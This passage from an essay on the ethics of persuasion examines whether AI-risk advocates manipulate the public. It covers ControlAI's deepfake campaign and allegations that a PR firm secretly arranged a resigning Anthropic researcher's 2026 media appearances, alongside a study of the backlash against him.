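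People don't have to disclose every motive. A recovering alcoholic can discuss beer without mentioning his drinking history. But the advocate's fear of AI bears directly on what her neighbours are deciding, since it determines whether any compromise will satisfy her. Withholding that fear also differs from withholding doubts about her own forecast, because her neighbours might well be more alarmed if she told them everything. She keeps quiet because she expects them to find her real reason strange and then trust her less about the water.

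### A reason she shares and puts first

Now suppose she thinks the strain on the reservoir would be reason enough to refuse permission, and she also fears extinction. She begins with the reservoir because her neighbours drink from it.

She could hardly be manipulating people just by choosing which reason to give first. Whitfield considers whether honest persuaders should have to share all their reasons, so that they can't choose among them strategically, but notes that this would be a heavy burden for someone with many. She wouldn't have time to go through all of hers on every doorstep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that even accurate information might manipulate people through its selection. Nutrition labels, for instance, may lead shoppers to think about health instead of taste. A leaflet about water likewise gets people to judge a data centre by its water use,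 but if she thinks that is a reasonable way to judge one, she isn't distracting them from anything.

She may also have a respectable reason for leaving extinction until later. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between a story about extinction and their own lives. If so, a listener who hears about extinction first may stop listening before considering the argument. She can wait until the listener is ready, as a teacher does with the hardest topic, without hiding her concern.

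The founder who described the trial recommends roughly this approach. He insists that catastrophic risk is important and that people should keep working on it, but he wants campaigns to start with harms closer to people's own lives and lead from there to a fuller picture. His main precedent is the case of Molly Russell, a British girl who died after Instagram's algorithm pushed harmful content to her. Her father went public, and the concern about children that followed helped to produce the Online Safety Act, which regulates far more than the harm that prompted it. Nobody had to pretend, because her father sincerely cared about the harm he spoke about.

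The post also includes the line "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." That is true, and such alliances need not be dishonest. A farmer worried about water and an advocate worried about extinction can oppose the same data centre and tell everyone why. The advocate's campaigning becomes manipulative if they pretend to be motivated by water.

His advice is harder to follow honestly when he suggests tracking which harms each audience is growing more concerned about and adjusting the message to match. An advocate with several sincere worries could do this for a while. But her view of how serious each harm is won't change weekly with the polls, so if her emphasis does, she will soon be calling something urgent when she doesn't think it is. On Klenk's account, she may be manipulating people even when the harm that polls best is one she worries about,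 if she chose it only because it polls best.

### ControlAI and the deepfake campaign

ControlAI, a campaign group, now warns politicians and the public directly that AI could cause human extinction. A member of the group has explained that it began with short campaigns, partly to get its funding started. These were about the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the European Union's AI Act, and deepfakes, which are fake images, videos or recordings of real people. The group talked about extinction then too, but also about many other things. The member doesn't want it to run more campaigns like the one on deepfakes, and he thinks that others who fear extinction should also say so.

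In the discussion that followed, one critic called the deepfake campaign misleading because he thought it had used cherry-picked statistics to make deepfakes look like a much bigger problem than they are. He also guessed that the group had acted in bad faith. He would be surprised if its members really thought deepfakes were so terrible, and he suspected they mostly wanted to slow AI down. He said that regulating AI substantially because of deepfakes would be a really bad idea if AI posed no risk of extinction.

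The critic's judgement that the law would do more harm than good in a world without extinction risk counts against ControlAI only if ControlAI shared it. A group can want a law mainly because it would slow AI down and still think deepfakes are a good enough reason to pass it. But if ControlAI's members privately agreed with the critic, they were asking the public to support the law for a reason they themselves thought inadequate.

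The member from ControlAI replied that the campaign had told people that deepfakes are often used for sexual abuse, fraud and harassment, and that anyone can make one from a single photograph or a ten-second recording. He then asked how serious the critic thought the group considered deepfakes, and how serious the campaign had made them look. He said he could understand the accusation if there was a large gap between the two.

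That is the right comparison on a trickery account. But he didn't answer the first question, though he was better placed than anyone to do so, and he didn't say whether the group would have wanted the same law if it had not feared extinction. He did say that he had probably spent more time on the subject than the critic had, and he invited the critic to make his case. This suggests that he thought the regulation worthwhile in itself, and the charge of bad faith is still only a guess.

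Even so, the campaign's supporters had an interest in knowing the group's larger aim, because a law designed to slow AI down might restrict much more than one designed to stop deepfakes. If ControlAI was talking publicly about extinction at the time, as its member says, it was not hiding that aim, but someone who saw only the deepfakes page would not have learned of it.

He also said that many people consider it dishonest for someone who works in AI policy and believes in extinction risk not to make that belief very clear. For example, he thought it would be bad if staff at the UK's AI Security Institute cared mainly about extinction, because the institute's report on trends in AI did not mention it. Another participant, who was glad that ControlAI had stopped campaigning on deepfakes, defended people who work quietly for better testing of AI or more funding for the institute. He thought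 nobody yet knew whether this was less effective than demanding an international moratorium, and he found ControlAI's evidence of its own success underwhelming.

That argument defends quiet work as a strategy, but the accusation was about honesty. Dowding's conditions offer a better defence. An official who asks for money to test AI systems, arguing that tests can catch dangerous behaviour, is giving a reason she accepts. Extinction is the extreme case of the danger she has named, and she needn't mention it every time. The critic's imagined deepfake campaigner is in a different position, because stopping fraud and preventing extinction are separate aims. The official would be in his position if someone asked what worried her most and she said biased hiring software instead of extinction.

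According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a ControlAI team of three used direct talk of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. But extinction seems to be the least effective message with the general public. An advocate who knows this and leads with extinction anyway is probably not choosing her reasons for their effect. Ng would think her wrong about extinction, but he says he respects the honesty of people whose concern is sincere.

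## Jacob Coxon's resignation: a sincere warning and how it was promoted

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He wrote openly about extinction, so Ng's charge that other campaigners adopt whatever worry polls best does not apply to him. Even one of his harshest critics accepts that he is afraid. The accusation against him is that he concealed who was helping him spread the warning.

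### The seven posts

Coxon said he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that can improve itself. He added that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

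The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes several of Coxon's other posts. In one, Coxon wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express their fear in private. In another, he described Anthropic's staff as people who understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, and so feel they must get there first. He thought a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He considered both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies were under but, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake.

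Coxon's language is frightening, but unlike the advocate's film, his posts contain no invented family or story about a virus. Much of what he wrote is testimony about what his colleagues believe. Outsiders can't easily check that, so readers had to decide whether to trust him.

By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to paddo, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. (One person can account for several views.) All three gave much the same warning, and paddo thinks Coxon's spread further because his former colleagues confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more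 than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 13 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Coxon's colleagues confirmed his most surprising claim, that people who build AI really do think it could kill everyone, but they did not confirm everything he said. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger gave himself ten years. In an essay published the day before, Amodei argued for pacing AI development but said this did not mean halting it, whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban.

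Some of the coverage was more alarming than the posts. Durante (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Burns It All Down as He Quits*, told Mediaite's readers that Coxon had warned AI "will kill us all", but Coxon had written "could". Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, explains why the word matters. Even if dangerous capabilities arrive by 2030, it takes separate arguments to show that a company will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard, and that they will then kill everybody. Coxon would share the blame for the headline only if he knew people were reading "could" as "will" and was content to let them. He seems to have kept the qualification on television too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who watched him talk to Anderson Cooper, reports that he said humanity *might* not be here in five years.

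### What he gave up

The best evidence that Coxon is sincere is that he gave up equity to leave Anthropic. He told Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been there for four months and that employees receive their first shares after six, so he left with none. He also said he was leaving the industry.

An action like this is evidence of a belief to the extent that people who hold the belief are more likely to do it than people who don't. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that Coxon is sincere. She guesses that 20% of alarmed researchers in his position would leave before their shares arrived, but only 4% of researchers who were faking alarm to get attention. Learning that he left early should raise her estimate to about 83%. If she thinks the prospect of fame would lead 10% of the fakers to leave early, her estimate should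 rise only to about 67%. So she has to consider what he gained by leaving as well as what he gave up.

Coxon did become famous, but he had little reason to expect it, since Sharma's resignation from the same company had attracted much less attention. If he had wanted only fame, he could have waited two months and had the shares as well. A cynic might say he gave them up to be more convincing, and he did use the sacrifice that way, telling Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Still, someone who gives up a fortune to be believed about a danger most likely thinks the danger is real.

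Coxon still has a financial interest in AI because he owns shares in OpenAI, but his message goes against that interest. He accused both companies of irresponsibility and suggested a ban that would presumably make his remaining shares less valuable.

He also volunteered to Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, which weakens his case. He said he was worried about what the pressure would lead to in future. If he had been inventing a scandal, he would have claimed to have seen safety compromised. Readers of his first post may well have thought he had seen this, since "neither company is acting responsibly" sounds like a report of skipped tests. He apparently meant that the race itself is irresponsible.

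His fear was also long-standing. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), he came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI could escape human control, while he was still at school. Will DePue, a former colleague, described him to the Wall Street Journal as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did. He therefore probably didn't make up his alarm for the occasion. But if he was already worried as a teenager, his worry now is weaker evidence of what goes on inside the companies than Mills suggests when she counts him among people who have seen AI's capabilities up close and are warning about what they saw.

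Giving up money or property for a belief has other limits as evidence. It doesn't show how likely a person thinks extinction is, since someone might resign over a 10% chance or a 60% chance. It doesn't show that the person is right, since members of doomsday cults have given away their houses. It also doesn't show that the person acted alone, since people who care enough about a cause to lose money over it are, if anything, more likely than others to accept help from those who share it.

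### The charge of orchestration

Ben Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence and has little patience with predictions that it will kill everyone. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he writes that he took the resignation more or less at face value until his son looked into it. He grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", but he thinks the press wrongly portrayed him as a programmer who took a fresh look at his work, got scared and quit. He says Coxon belonged to an organised movement before he joined either company, chose his moment, and went public with the support of effective altruists who know how to manipulate the media.

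In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) makes the broader allegation that a network of political action committees, philanthropies, research groups and advocates ran a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

Some of these comments don't accuse Coxon of anything. Goertzel describes him as a long-standing believer, and DePue describes him as a normal researcher. Both can be right if fear of extinction is normal at these companies, and Hubinger's reply suggests that it is fairly common. Choosing a good moment to resign isn't sinister either. It would matter, though, if Coxon hid something people needed to know to judge him.

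Sceptics pointed to the timing. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. The blogger paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees not to publish it until a set time. The timing does show that Coxon planned his announcement with at least one journalist, but he can hardly have meant to keep that secret, since the article quoted him.

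The more serious allegation came on 24 September from Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet. SmokingJoe (2026) copied its announcement to a discussion forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. According to Pirate Wires, Coxon had insisted he was not working with any third-party organisations, but sources said his interviews were being booked by DEY, a public relations firm whose clients include many prominent AI safety advocates. One source, whom Pirate Wires described as having direct knowledge, said DEY had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's going public.

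Pirate Wires did not name its sources, and its announcement includes no reply from Coxon or DEY. The claim about Soares depends on one person's account, and neither that claim nor the one about Coxon's interviews has been confirmed.

The claims would also mean different things if they were true. An unknown researcher whose post gets a hundred million views will receive more interview requests than he can answer, and he might ask a professional to schedule them the next morning even if he had planned and written everything himself. But if the firm had booked Soares before the post, it would have had to know what was coming.

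Even then, the firm's interviews can't explain most of the post's reach. When Mills published her article, about a day after the resignation, the post already had more than 115 million views, about two thirds of the 173 million it had reached by late September. Coxon's Fox News interview came out the following day. If anyone's publicity work helped the post spread so quickly, it was done before the thread appeared or within hours of it, and the only public evidence for that is one newspaper story and three early shares.

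### Johnston's study of the backlash

Coxon's critics soon faced the same accusation. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called the attack a distraction from the public's growing concern. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) tries to trace the source of such attacks.

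Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had circulated for some time and rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups that the AI industry supports. Others had no known connection to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

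Johnston is not a neutral observer, as he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has often criticised AI companies. He concedes that many well-funded groups are also working to draw public attention to AI risk, and that people should be sceptical of any powerful interest group. He concludes that the accusation of running a messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

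The study supports a weaker conclusion. Johnston searched for accounts that were attacking AI safety, so his sample can show who the loudest attackers were but not what share of the criticism came from people with ties to the industry. People with ties to an organisation also don't necessarily take instructions from it. A coordinated campaign would produce a sudden rise in attacks, but so would many irritated people reading the same viral thread on the same evening. If three quick shares of Coxon's thread are poor evidence of a plot, the spike is equally poor evidence. It would have helped if Johnston had collected posts *supporting* Coxon in the same way, to see whether they looked any less organised.

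Johnston also asks whether the backlash was earnest scepticism or a coordinated campaign, but it could easily have been both. An investor may sincerely believe that regulating AI would be a disaster and still coordinate his posts with friends. He would then be in much the same position as Coxon in Goertzel's account, and sincerity would excuse both of them to the same extent.

Some of the attacks on Coxon were false. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's prediction but complains that people lied about how long he had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, whose reply appears in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, after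 more than two years at OpenAI. Bremmer may just have believed what he had read, but anyone who knew the true figure and kept repeating the smaller one was manipulating people on the trickery account, however sincerely they thought Coxon was wrong about AI.

### Whether it mattered that he seemed to act alone

Getting help without announcing it is usually innocent. Authors have publicists and politicians have speechwriters, and few people feel deceived when they learn of it. An advocate who hides her helpers misleads people only if they have drawn some conclusion from her appearing to work alone.

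Coxon's audience had several reasons to trust him. Markey (2026), in *One on One*, introduced him to Fox News listeners as a researcher who had helped build the technology. Mills's headline was about the shares Coxon gave up. Goertzel took at face value a story in which Coxon was a lone programmer following his conscience.

Even if DEY booked Coxon's interviews, he had still worked at both companies and given up the shares, and his testimony about what his colleagues believe is no less reliable. Marcus thinks Coxon is in a position to give that testimony, though he considers much of the rest speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. Hubinger and the others then confirmed the central point under their own names while still employed by Anthropic, and their evidence doesn't depend on who arranged Coxon's interviews.

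A publicist's involvement would cast doubt on the impression that Coxon was acting alone out of conscience, and people have a sensible reason to care about that. Hundreds of people leave AI companies. Some are alarmed and some are reassured, but most are bored or can earn more elsewhere. A firm that works for people who are worried about AI will promote the alarmed ones. Viewers who knew that a firm had put Coxon on the air would wonder whom it had left out, but those who thought they had come across him by chance might take him as typical of people who leave. Similarly, if Coxon and Soares appeared on different programmes in the same week, viewers might conclude that alarm was suddenly widespread. If one firm had arranged both appearances, the men's arguments would be just as good, but the timing would no longer be evidence of widespread alarm.

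So the help, if he had it, was relevant to at least one thing viewers were likely to infer. Whether he manipulated them depends on what he did about it. Suppose nobody asked about the firm, and he never mentioned it because he didn't think it mattered. By Noggle's persuader-relative standard, he would not have manipulated anyone, since he would not have steered people away from anything he considered relevant.

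But according to Pirate Wires, he denied it. If he knew that DEY was arranging his interviews and told the public that he was working with nobody, he was trying to give people a false belief about himself. The sincerity defence would then fail at its fourth premise, even though his belief in the catastrophe is as well attested as anyone's. He could not easily argue that the firm's role was irrelevant, because then he would have had no reason to lie about it. He might say that people would have dismissed a true warning if they had known about the publicist. Anna has the same reason for keeping facts from Bob, but it is weaker here because she only kept quiet, while he would have lied.

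Coxon's denial may also have an innocent explanation. He may have hired the firm afterwards, in which case his answer was true. Or he may have understood "third-party organisations" to mean a campaign group that paid him or told him what to say, and not thought of someone who managed his schedule. That would be an honest misunderstanding, though Baron might call it reckless to answer so loosely with that many people listening. Pirate Wires' announcement does not give the dates that would settle the matter.

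If Coxon deliberately concealed the firm, both Noggle and those who define manipulation as hidden influence would call that manipulative. They disagree about the advocate's film, where the hidden influence is a psychological mechanism that people can fail to notice without believing anything false about the speaker. But a publicist can stay hidden only if people go on thinking that he doesn't exist, so concealing him is itself a trick.

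The two accounts could still lead to different conclusions if Coxon merely misunderstood the question. The audience would not have known about the firm's part in the publicity, which might be manipulation to someone who counts any influence that people fail to notice, but nobody would have been trying to deceive them. Either way, he could have avoided the dispute by saying in his first interview that a public relations firm was helping him with the calls. This would probably have done him very little harm, since his strongest evidence was the word of colleagues who had not left.
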